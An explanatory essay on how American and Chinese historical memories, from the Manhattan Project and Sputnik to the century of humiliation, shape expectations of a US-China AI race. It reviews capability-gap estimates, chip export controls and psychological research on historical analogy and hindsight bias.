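# How American and Chinese historical memories shape what each expects of an AI race

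## The competition and the two pasts

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and officials in Washington often describe the relationship between the two countries as a race. An "AI race" is a competition between two countries to reach some decisive level of AI first. Americans remember technological contests with Germany and the Soviet Union that their country won. Chinese leaders and schoolbooks dwell on defeats by better-armed foreign powers after 1840 and on the embargoes of the twentieth century. People who predict how the AI competition will go often argue from these memories, since nobody has lived through a contest over advanced AI.

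Specialists dispute whether "race" is the right word. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a 2026 podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, the China technology researcher Kyle Chan and the former White House official R. David Edelman both rejected the frame. Chan argued that the two countries want different things. American laboratories are chasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, while Chinese policy aims to put AI to use throughout the economy (how little Beijing cares about AGI is in dispute). In CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary argue that either country might struggle to finish the race without the other, because Chinese companies raise money on American stock exchanges and American companies such as Airbnb run Chinese models.

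### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The strongest models are American, the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese, and a few months separate them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the gap in days. On 3 December 2026 the best publicly available model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, with 368 points on an index for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 337, the highest score among open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone may download and run. Anthropic's previous model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka could count only public releases, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

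Most other estimates of the gap are a little longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that a Chinese model from June 2026 roughly equalled an OpenAI model from the previous December. However, Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, recorded that Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored several American flagships on one popular index when it came out, and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5.

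Chinese state media prefer to give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record, and Caixin Global (2026) reported a similar 2.7 percent from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Percentages and months can describe the same gap, but the percentage can make it sound smaller. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored about 6 percent below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while OpenAI's o3 had passed DeepSeek's score in April, more than seven months earlier. Seven months of progress at the frontier had raised the top score by only about 5 percent.

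The choice of test matters as much as the choice of unit. On a well-known public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored the Chinese GLM-5.2 at 91 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96. On CAISI's own private test, in which a model must rebuild a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent can therefore cite real numbers when he says that China is "trailing substantially", and so can a Beijing newspaper that reports near-parity.

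China is years behind the United States in chips. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that in 2026 it will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than the American firm Nvidia. Epoch AI's longer study of the same question compares 1.5 million Huawei chips with 5.9 million from Nvidia, with each Huawei chip delivering about a seventh of the computation on paper. Huawei's best chip has half the computing power of a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. These figures cover only two companies, however, and Chinese firms have also used foreign chips and rented data centres abroad, though new American rules will restrict both, according to Kok, Tian and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far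 from over*.

Chinese models trail American ones by months, although Chinese chips trail by years. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, attributes much of the progress to capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models, for instance by training on their answers. Edelman points to the efficiency that the chip shortage forced on Chinese engineers. Both may be right, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts. If extraction accounts for most of the progress, a crackdown on it should slow Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a nine-month gap on roughly those grounds.

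China leads in some areas outside the laboratory. Gray and Gary count about two million factory robots in China in 2024 against fewer than 400,000 in the United States, and Chinese power stations generate more than twice as much electricity as American ones. Surveys of how many people and firms use AI contradict one another, so it is unclear which country uses it more.

### Memory, history and analogy

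Historical memory is the version of a nation's past that its schools, leaders and media keep alive, and it may differ from what historians find. Historians have to support their accounts with documents, and a rival with better documents can overturn them. National memory isn't tested this way, and people keep the parts that explain who they are and whom they should fear.

The Korean War shows the difference. The Asan Forum's *The Evolution of Chinese Thinking, 1985-2025, about the Cold War in Asia* describes an official Chinese version in which the war was a test of resistance to American aggression. Historians who read the Soviet archives after 1991 concluded that the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung planned the invasion of the South and that Stalin approved it. Some Chinese scholars published serious work on Korea in the 1990s. They later had less room to do so, and a journal closed in 2004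 after North Korean objections. The essay is a critic's account of official writing, which is good evidence of what the Chinese leadership wants people to remember but weaker evidence of what they believe.

American memory is also selective, even without a censor. Popular accounts of the atomic bomb describe a close race with Germany, although German scientists were nowhere near a working weapon when the war in Europe ended.

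Memory enters policy mostly through historical analogy, when people expect a present case to go as a remembered one did. American analogies for AI come largely from three episodes. During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb, in part because physicists feared that Germany would build one first. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and a shocked Congress funded a space agency and better science teaching. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up, which many Americans remember as a victory for their economy and technology.

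The Chinese memories begin with the First Opium War, which started in 1839. It opened what the Chinese call the century of humiliation, the period up to 1949 in which foreign powers defeated and partly occupied the country. After 1949, the United States and its allies embargoed strategic goods, and in 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its technical advisers. The memories also include the Soviet collapse, as a warning to China's own ruling communist party.

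Neither country has a single memory. In the United States, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum speaks of an "AI arms race" that the country "cannot lose", while Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, has argued with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier for a strategy closer to China's, with more weight on practical uses. Chan describes American developers racing one another to AGI, a race that would go on if China dropped out. In China, a minority of scholars kept blaming the Stalinist system for the Soviet collapse after the official explanation had shifted to Mikhail Gorbachev's betrayal. According to the Asan Forum essay, Chinese internet users still rage over land that Tsarist Russia took from China, a grievance that the leadership plays down because Moscow is now a partner.

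Historical memories may influence policy or only help justify it. Edelman thinks American officials invoke the race with China largely to justify what they already wanted to do. He said that appeals to competition work on Americans, as they did in the Soviet era. He considers the idea of a race more deeply rooted in Chinese policy, though leaders there also use it as a tool. If he is right, a historical analogy in a speech is poor evidence of why a government acted. It can still be evidence of what the speaker wants the public to expect, and the other country's officials read the speech too.

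### Export controls, verification and restraint

Most forecasts that people draw from these memories concern three kinds of policy. One is export controls, which are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In this competition they mainly cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The United States and its allies impose them on China, which has export controls of its own.

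Verification means checking that another state is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can visit a site, satellites can photograph it, and instruments can monitor it from inside. Arms-control inspectors could count missiles, but an AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy in minutes, so inspectors would have to count something else, such as chips or the data centres that house them.

Restraint means choosing not to build, release or use something, in the hope that the other side will do the same. A government might keep AI out of the systems that launch nuclear weapons, or a company might hold back a model that is good at breaking into networks. A company can add safeguards to a closed model after release, because every request passes through its own computers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, as CAISI points out, so restraint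 with these models has to come before publication. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, this affects Beijing's choices more than Washington's.

A state that cannot verify its rival's restraint will hold back only as far as it trusts that rival, and Americans and Chinese have drawn different lessons from their pasts about whom to trust. The question of trust has become more pressing in 2026. When Xi Jinping was preparing to visit Washington in September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) tied the importance of the debate over AI's dangers to his meeting with Donald Trump. The two presidents met in Shenzhen in November.

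### From event to test

Finding out what each remembered event leads people to expect of AI, and whether those expectations hold up, takes four steps. The first is to establish what happened, as far as historians can tell. The second is to identify the lesson that leaders, soldiers or the public drew from it, which may fit the event badly. The third is to work out what that lesson leads people to expect of AI, such as that controls will work or that a rival will cheat. The last is to check whether anything has happened since that could have proved the expectation wrong.

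A case too recent for the schoolbooks shows how the steps fit together. The chairmen who introduce the House committee's report on Chinese AI models write, "The United States has seen this movie before." They are referring to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to pay for its removal. The chairmen conclude that cheap Chinese technology becomes established before Washington reacts and then costs billions to remove. They expect Chinese open-weight models to follow the same pattern.

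The evidence so far supports the part of the analogy about adoption, but the part about removal remains open. The committee found Chinese models in wide use across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. Edelman has heard privately from American companies that are uneasy about Chinese models but run them anyway because they cost a twentieth as much. A radio mast needs parts and updates from its maker, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can run it without the developer's help and may be able to replace it in far less time than it takes to rebuild a network. Nobody will know how expensive switching is until many American firms try it.

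People often complicate tests of this kind by acting on their forecasts, which can change the result. Chan thinks that American export controls slow Chinese laboratories now and push Chinese policymakers towards self-reliance in the longer run. Someone who supported controls because they expected China to build its own chip industry could see that expectation come true partly because of the controls.

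The other difficulty is that many forecasts, such as "China will catch up," lack a measure. China had almost caught up according to the Stanford percentages that Caixin Global reported in April 2026, but was still half a year behind according to CAISI's comparison three months later.

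## How a remembered event becomes a forecast

People turn a remembered event into a forecast by analogy. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) describes three steps in this reasoning. A person recalls an old case, matches some of its features with those of the new case, and then infers that the two share other features as well. The last step produces the forecast, because the new case has no outcome yet and the person infers that it will end as the old one did.

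When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Harry Truman thought first of Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, uses this example to show that analogies often come before analysis. In both cases an army had attacked a weaker neighbour. But Truman also assumed something nobody in Washington could observe, that the attacker would go on to bigger wars unless somebody stopped it, as Japan, Italy and Germany had done. In July he told Congress that appeasement "leads only to further aggression and ultimately to war." The invasion was in fact Kim Il Sung's plan, approved by Stalin, which fits the 1930s less well.

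The United States and China are both developing AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did with rockets. Because of this similarity, people who expect an AI race assume that there is a finish line, that the rival is heading for it and that whoever gets there first wins a lasting prize. They then forecast that the slower country will lose. Specialists disagree about these assumptions, including whether China is heading for AGI at all.

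Anyone who draws an analogy also decides which differences to ignore. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* makes this point about Ukraine. Critics of a settlement with Russia have compared it to the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. To make that comparison, they have to treat Russia's nuclear weapons, which Nazi Germany did not have, as an unimportant difference.

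### Which events come to mind

Truman could have thought of many other wars. Jervis listed the factors that make one event come to mind sooner than another, and most have nothing to do with the case at hand. People more readily recall events that are of a common kind, that mattered greatly to their own country, or that they took part in. They also favour events that fit what they already believe, and they are quicker to use an analogy if they know few others. Taking part probably has more effect when the event proved the person right. Anthony Eden resigned from the British government in 1938 over its foreign policy, and the Second World War vindicated him. Jervis thought this probably made Eden quicker to see another Hitler in the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser.

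A leader's age matters too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) argues that people base their sense of how the world works on a formative adult experience and the latest event that looks similar, which is a very small sample. Xi Jinping was 38 when the Soviet Union broke up. Nobody now in power in Beijing is old enough to remember the century of humiliation, so any influence it has on them comes through school, family and ceremony, and from its importance to the country.

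Jervis also suggested that nations with little history of international politics, such as the United States, rely more heavily on the few big events they have had. China has a far longer past to draw on, but its schoolbooks concentrate on the years after 1840, so Chinese officials may not use many more analogies than American officials do.

Countries draw strong lessons from both their successes and their disasters, and either kind of lesson can mislead them. Jervis reversed the philosopher George Santayana's warning about people who forget history: "Those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes." Norway stayed out of the First World War, which persuaded Norwegians that they could stay out of the next one. Germany invaded in 1940, and the disaster helped persuade Norway to join NATO.

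A remembered disaster makes people more alert to a danger without making the danger more common. Jervis pointed out that Hitler's career makes officials more ready to see a conqueror in ambiguous evidence, but does not change the odds that some other state is planning conquest. Likewise, the moon race may make Americans quicker to read an ambiguous Chinese policy paper as a sign that China is racing to AGI, but it does not make it more likely that China is doing so.

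In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that people also learn how an event ended without paying much attention to why, so the lessons they draw are "superficial and overgeneralized". E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* says this happens because people confuse the features of an event that stand out with those that mattered. The British and French concession at Munich stands out, and "never concede" is an easy lesson to remember, but it leaves out how unusual Hitler's aims were. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) cites a 1973 study by the historian Ernest May, which found that policymakers tend to rely on the first comparison that occurs to them without testing whether it fits.

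Sometimes people remember no event that resembles the one they face. Jervis thought misperceptions were hardest to correct when people lacked the relevant concept altogether. His example was mid-nineteenth-century China, whose image of the Western world was badly wrong and slow to improve. He added that people can sometimes learn quickly in such cases, because gross mistakes make their misunderstanding obvious. Advanced AI may present Washington and Beijing with the same difficulty. If so, both will rely on analogies that fit poorly, and much will depend on how soon they discover their mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do first.

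### Khong's framework and the Vietnam decisions of 1965

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the decisions of 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson committed the United States to a ground war in Vietnam. Khong argued that officials use an analogy for six "diagnostic tasks": defining the situation, judging the stakes, finding a possible response, estimating whether that response will work, judging whether it is morally right, and looking out for its dangers.

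Johnson's advisers mostly argued from Munich, the Korean War and the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954. Korea mattered most in Khong's account. The French case gave nearly opposite answers:

| Task | Answer from Korea | Answer from the French defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A communist state is attacking its neighbour | Nationalists are fighting a foreign power |
| Judge the stakes | Successful aggression will lead to a wider war | A long, losing war will cost more prestige than an early exit |
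| Find a response | Send troops | Negotiate and leave |
| Estimate success | Good, since South Korea survived | Poor, since a large French force failed |
| Judge morality | Defending a victim of attack is right | Outsiders would be fighting a national movement |
| Look out for dangers | China may enter the war | Support at home may collapse |

Khong's explanation relies heavily on the danger of Chinese intervention. China had entered the Korean War in late 1950, as American-led forces neared its border. Johnson's advisers feared a repeat, so they rejected the harshest options against North Vietnam and settled on gradual escalation. Hostility to communism can explain why Johnson went to war, but it explains less well why he limited it.

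George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, pressed the comparison between America's war in Vietnam and France's. At the end of June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, examined it in *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965) and concluded that the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous." Bundy wrote that France had fielded about 470,000 men against 350,000 Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, and had been fighting for seven years. The Americans and South Vietnamese had 320,000 against at most 194,000 Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. He also described France as a colonial power with unstable governments and a public that disliked the war, and cited a poll that put approval of Johnson's handling of Vietnam at 62 percent.

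Bundy had tested the analogy far more carefully than the policymakers May studied usually did, and it still misled him. He was comparing France at the end of its war in Vietnam with the United States near the beginning of its own. Public support and troop numbers both changed within three years. He also gave only one sentence to North Vietnam's regular army of more than 300,000, which he placed "in the background".

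### What the experiments found

Documents can show which analogies officials used, but not what those officials would have decided without them. An experimenter can get closer to an answer by giving everyone the same problem and changing only the reminder of the past.

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the American psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students for advice on an invented crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. He varied incidental details so that the crisis recalled either Munich and the Second World War or the Vietnam War. For example, refugees fled in railway boxcars in the first version and in small boats in the second. Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more interventionist American response, although the boxcars had no bearing on whether intervention would work.

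Gilovich found the same effect in sport when he asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The groups were small, so the experiments are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

Larger and more recent experiments have found much weaker effects. Ghilani and colleagues used real events in four studies with a total of 1,282 participants. In the first two, people read that either harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich had caused World War II. They then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in its nuclear negotiations with Iran, and estimated how Iran would behave. Anyone who applied the lesson should have expected trouble when American policy repeated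 the mistake they had read about. Neither the 132 participants in the first study, most of them Belgian students, nor the 392 British participants in the second did so overall, and only the less informed leaned that way.

The third study did find an overall effect. Its 361 participants read about American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998, and a closing paragraph said either that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001 or that they had prevented a worse attack. Those who read that the strikes had backfired expected less from Italy's campaign against Islamic State. But the difference was only about four points on a scale from minus 100 to plus 100, and the unadjusted averages differ in the opposite direction, so this is weak evidence. A fourth study, with 397 participants, presented Kosovo's independence referendum as either a major or a minor cause of the war there, asked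 about the future of Catalonia, and found no effect.

Across the four studies combined, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Among participants who knew less than average about the current situation, it was 0.24, which is still small. In the third study, participants who thought the old and new cases were dissimilar shifted about as much as those who thought them alike, so people did not have to accept the comparison for the lesson to affect them.

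Blair and colleagues report a clearer effect, but they measured approval, whereas Ghilani and colleagues measured what people expected to happen. In three survey experiments, 4,444 Americans read about a foreign crisis in which the president either did or did not justify a policy with a historical analogy. The analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications. Voters may simply like a president to have reasons, and accept history as one.

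None of these experiments tested serving officials, and all drew their participants from the United States or Europe. Ghilani and colleagues suspect that people who know a great deal may rely on analogies as much as people who know very little, which would fit the many documented cases of policymakers relying on them. They found no sign of this in their own data, though the studies may have been too small to detect it.

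### Reasoning or justification

Edelman suspects that American officials invoke the race with China to justify what they already wanted, and research on the 1991 Gulf War found a similar pattern in Congress. Taylor and Rourke's *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (1995) examined whether Munich and Vietnam influenced members' decisions on American policy after Iraq seized Kuwait. Members reasoning from Munich should favour force, while those reasoning from Vietnam should be wary of it. Taylor and Rourke concluded that ideology and party determined the choice and that members mostly added the analogy afterwards. A study in Chile, cited by Blair and colleagues, similarly found that comparing police brutality with repression under Augusto Pinochet raised support for police reform only among people who already leaned towards it.

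Khong answers this objection with private documents. Officials who used analogies only to sell a policy would have little use for them in secret meetings, but Johnson's advisers used them there repeatedly. The U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* record a White House discussion in July 1965 at which Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, opposed a diplomatic move because it would "harden the enemy". The same day, he compared American hesitation with the West's passivity at Munich.

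Officials may try to sell a policy even in private, because they have to persuade their colleagues too. Bundy's private memorandum argued against the one comparison that predicted defeat, just as the government was preparing to send more troops.

Letters and diaries come closer to showing how a person thinks without an audience. The historian Inboden quotes a letter of 31 December 1990 in which President George H. W. Bush asked his five children how many lives earlier force against Hitler might have saved. By then Bush had hundreds of thousands of troops in the Gulf, so he may have been reassuring himself about a choice he had already made. His diary for 25 February 1991 is better evidence, because he had not yet decided when to stop the war. "We don't want to have another draw, another Vietnam, a sloppy ending," he wrote. He halted the war within days and left Saddam Hussein in power, so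 the fear of another Vietnam did not by itself determine when he stopped.

The two accounts of the Gulf War may both be right. A party line gave members of Congress a ready answer on whether to fight, while Bush faced questions of timing and war aims that had no party line. Memory and policy can also influence each other, as Jervis noted. American beliefs about why the country went to war in 1917 affected its foreign policy in the 1930s, and the isolationism of those years probably affected how historians wrote about 1917.

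Some kinds of evidence would help to show whether an analogy guided a decision or only justified it. If it guided the decision, it should appear in the records before the decision does, and people in the same party who lived through different events should give different advice. The analogy should also explain details that a general preference leaves open, as Korea does in Khong's explanation of gradual escalation, and it should sometimes lead people to conclusions they would have preferred to avoid. If officials are only justifying a policy, they will probably keep it when someone refutes the analogy, and find another analogy to support it.

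Most of this evidence isn't yet available for AI, because both governments' internal papers will probably stay closed for decades. Public behaviour is a rough substitute. An official who calls AI an arms race but also approves selling advanced chips to the rival is probably not reasoning from that analogy.

### Knowing how the race ended

People who reason from a past race or merely cite it know who won, and that knowledge distorts their picture of the contest. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) measured this distortion in *I Knew It Would Happen*, using President Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow. Before the trips, they asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Afterwards, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their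 estimates.

About three-quarters of the students remembered giving a higher chance than they had actually given to events they believed had happened. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, students who had first given an outcome a 20 percent chance remembered giving it about 61 percent. The shift appeared in 67 percent of students after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. The tendency to remember giving a lower chance to events that had not happened was much weaker. Only about half of the students were in class for the second round, and some others answered by post, so the exact proportions are less certain than the direction.

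In Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* experiments, people who were told how an episode had turned out judged that outcome more likely, even when the report was false. Fischhoff called this tendency "creeping determinism". The report also changed which facts people considered relevant. They were largely unaware of its influence, and overestimated both what they would have known without it and what other people had known.

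Creeping determinism makes past contests look more instructive about an AI race than they are. Americans know that their country reached the moon first, so Soviet weaknesses that were hard to judge in 1960 look obvious now. Americans may then expect China's weaknesses to be as easy to identify. Fischhoff's later report, *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, describes this as a common error of historical judgment, in which people exaggerate how predictable a future event is when they can find a similar past event.

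Another trap described in the report is that people notice the cases in which two things occurred together and neglect the rest. They remember when rain followed cloud-seeding, and forget when it rained without seeding or stayed dry after it. To know whether racing benefits countries, one has to count those that raced and gained, those that raced and lost, and those that held back and did well or badly. Nations mostly remember the races that were won or lost dramatically, because a race that ended without a winner, or that one side quietly declined to run, leaves little to describe in a schoolbook.

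In 1968 Jervis advised people to decide beforehand what evidence would count for and against a belief, so that they would recognise a surprise when it came. Someone who expects chip controls to keep China behind in AI could write down how large the gap will be, by what measure and on what date. Without such a record, the forecaster will probably remember, as the Israeli students did, having expected whatever happened.

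## American memories of technological races

Most of what Americans remember about technological races comes from four contests: the atomic bomb, the response to Sputnik, the long-range missiles of the late 1950s and the flight to the Moon. The United States finished ahead in all four, but in the bomb and missile races Americans were badly wrong about what the other side was doing.

### The atomic bomb

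German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that such a bomb was conceivable. The letter also said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled, a possible sign of its intentions. In 1942 the American Army took charge of the research, which became the Manhattan Project.

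Hitler decided against a sprint for a bomb in June of that same year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the materials and workers. A small German team kept experimenting with reactors but never achieved a sustained chain reaction.

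In late 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Strasbourg and learned from a German physicist's papers that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the American project only because he feared a German bomb, and he left, though almost everyone else stayed. By then the project employed more than 100,000 people, and its planners had been discussing Japanese targets since 1943. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

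The physicists could not have known in 1942 what Alsos would find, and the Bulletin's article concedes that they were right to start. It also lists as drawbacks that the project took 0.4 percent of American output in 1944 and gave Soviet spies a working design to copy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years.

Popular memory has made the German threat more definite than it was. *Protecting America's Future* (Kadish, 2026) opens its defence of President Trump's AI strategy by asking readers to picture Einstein warning Roosevelt that Nazi Germany "has the scientists and the means" to build the weapon, a warning much stronger than the one Einstein gave.

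### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put a satellite the size of a beach ball into orbit. A rocket able to do that could also carry a warhead to America. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite blew up on the pad in front of television cameras. President Dwight Eisenhower was calmer than the public, partly because U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet bases since 1956, but he couldn't tell voters about the flights.

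An Army rocket launched the first American satellite in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the government had set up NASA and a Pentagon agency for advanced research, and Congress had voted roughly a billion dollars for education, mainly in science, mathematics and languages. Much of this was useful regardless of what the Soviets did next, which is one reason Americans remember Sputnik fondly.

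Americans were right that Soviet rockets were more powerful than theirs, but they overestimated how many missiles the Soviets had. In August 1958 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on this "missile gap". Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear adviser to the government, later wrote that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four" ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which is still fewer than the American total, but historians now accept a number close to Ellsberg's.

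American analysts had very little evidence about Soviet missiles. U-2 flights covered only part of Soviet territory and ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. So the analysts estimated what Soviet factories could build and assumed that Soviet leaders would want to build it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this assumption by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In fact, the first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to fuel, and the Soviets deployed only a handful while they waited for a better one. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, also had an interest in high estimates and produced the highest. The Army and Navy dissented but, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, were ignored. In 1961, satellite photographs confirmed that the Soviets had few ICBMs.

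The United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and historians usually say he did so partly to make up for Soviet inferiority. The Bulletin's article also blames the sprint for hastening the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. That is only partly fair, since the ICBM programme had top priority from 1955, before anyone spoke of a missile gap.

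### The Moon

The Moon race had a finish line because Kennedy chose one. In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit, Kennedy wrote to his vice president asking for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". The Soviets had already achieved most of the firsts then within reach. A Moon landing was ambitious enough that both countries would need a new rocket, which removed the Soviet head start. In May Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and two American astronauts landed there on 20 July 1969.

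The Soviet Union did take part in the Moon race, although it approved a landing programme only in 1964 and kept it secret. Its giant N1 rocket failed on all four launches, and Moscow denied until 1989 that it had been racing. Kennedy was less committed to a race than people remember. In September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together.

The Moon race also had a clear end. The last American astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and losing did the Soviet Union little military harm because the two countries were competing for prestige.

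### The lesson that survived

Most Americans concluded from all four contests that a country that sprints will win, and that winning will make it safe. Many would add the end of the Cold War as a fifth example, crediting President Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. In hindsight, a victory makes the alarm that came before it look necessary.

American memories of these races omit two parts of the record. First, Germany was not building a bomb at scale and the Soviet Union was not mass-producing ICBMs, so in both cases the United States was responding to an overestimate of its rival. Second, the safety it gained lasted less time than the memories suggest, four years in the case of the atomic bomb.

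The lesson Americans remember encourages them to assume that an AI race has an end, that the rival is moving as fast as it can, and that the winner gains a lasting advantage. It also makes restraint look like losing. The forgotten part of the history would direct attention to gathering intelligence on rivals, because Americans corrected their mistaken beliefs about German physicists and Soviet missiles only after they could see the laboratories and launch sites for themselves.

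### From the Moon to AGI

Comparisons between AI and the Cold War became common in 2018. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications on the subject and traces the phrase "AI Cold War" to an article in the magazine *Wired* that October. Calling a contest a cold war, rather than a competition, presents the other country as an external threat, which can justify measures a government would not otherwise take. It also invites the public to expect the contest to end as the Cold War did.

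The Manhattan Project comparison reached formal policy advice on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would put the project's orders ahead of others. All twelve approved the report. Its introduction lists AI, batteries, aviation and chips among the industries in which China seeks global dominance. That claim about industrial policy falls well short of showing that Beijing is racing to AGI.

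Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and needed far less computing power than people expected. Within days Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Chinese writers had used the same phrase for the victories of Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in both countries discussed R1. American officials treated DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips as proof that export controls leaked, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua treated it as proof that they had failed. Neither government concluded from R1's efficiency that it needed fewer data centres.

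Schumer warned that the United States risked losing its lead, and nearly two years later it still has it. Estimates of whether the lead has shrunk depend on the measure used. The shock resembled Sputnik in that the rival's achievement was real and the alarm was about what it implied, but it produced nothing like the science-teaching law of 1958.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July 2025, opens by describing a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, which the country must win "Just like we won the space race". On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching a programme to speed up science with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's announcement the same day, *President Trump Launches the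 Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), credits "the legacy of the Apollo Program" instead. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program had little in common apart from their size and success, which seems to be why the White House chose them for comparison.

Funding is a fair test of whether officials meant the comparison to the Manhattan Project. In 1944 that project used a share of US economic output that would equal more than 100 billion dollars a year today. Scientific American reported that the Genesis order had no defined budget. The order also came after deep cuts to federal research grants.

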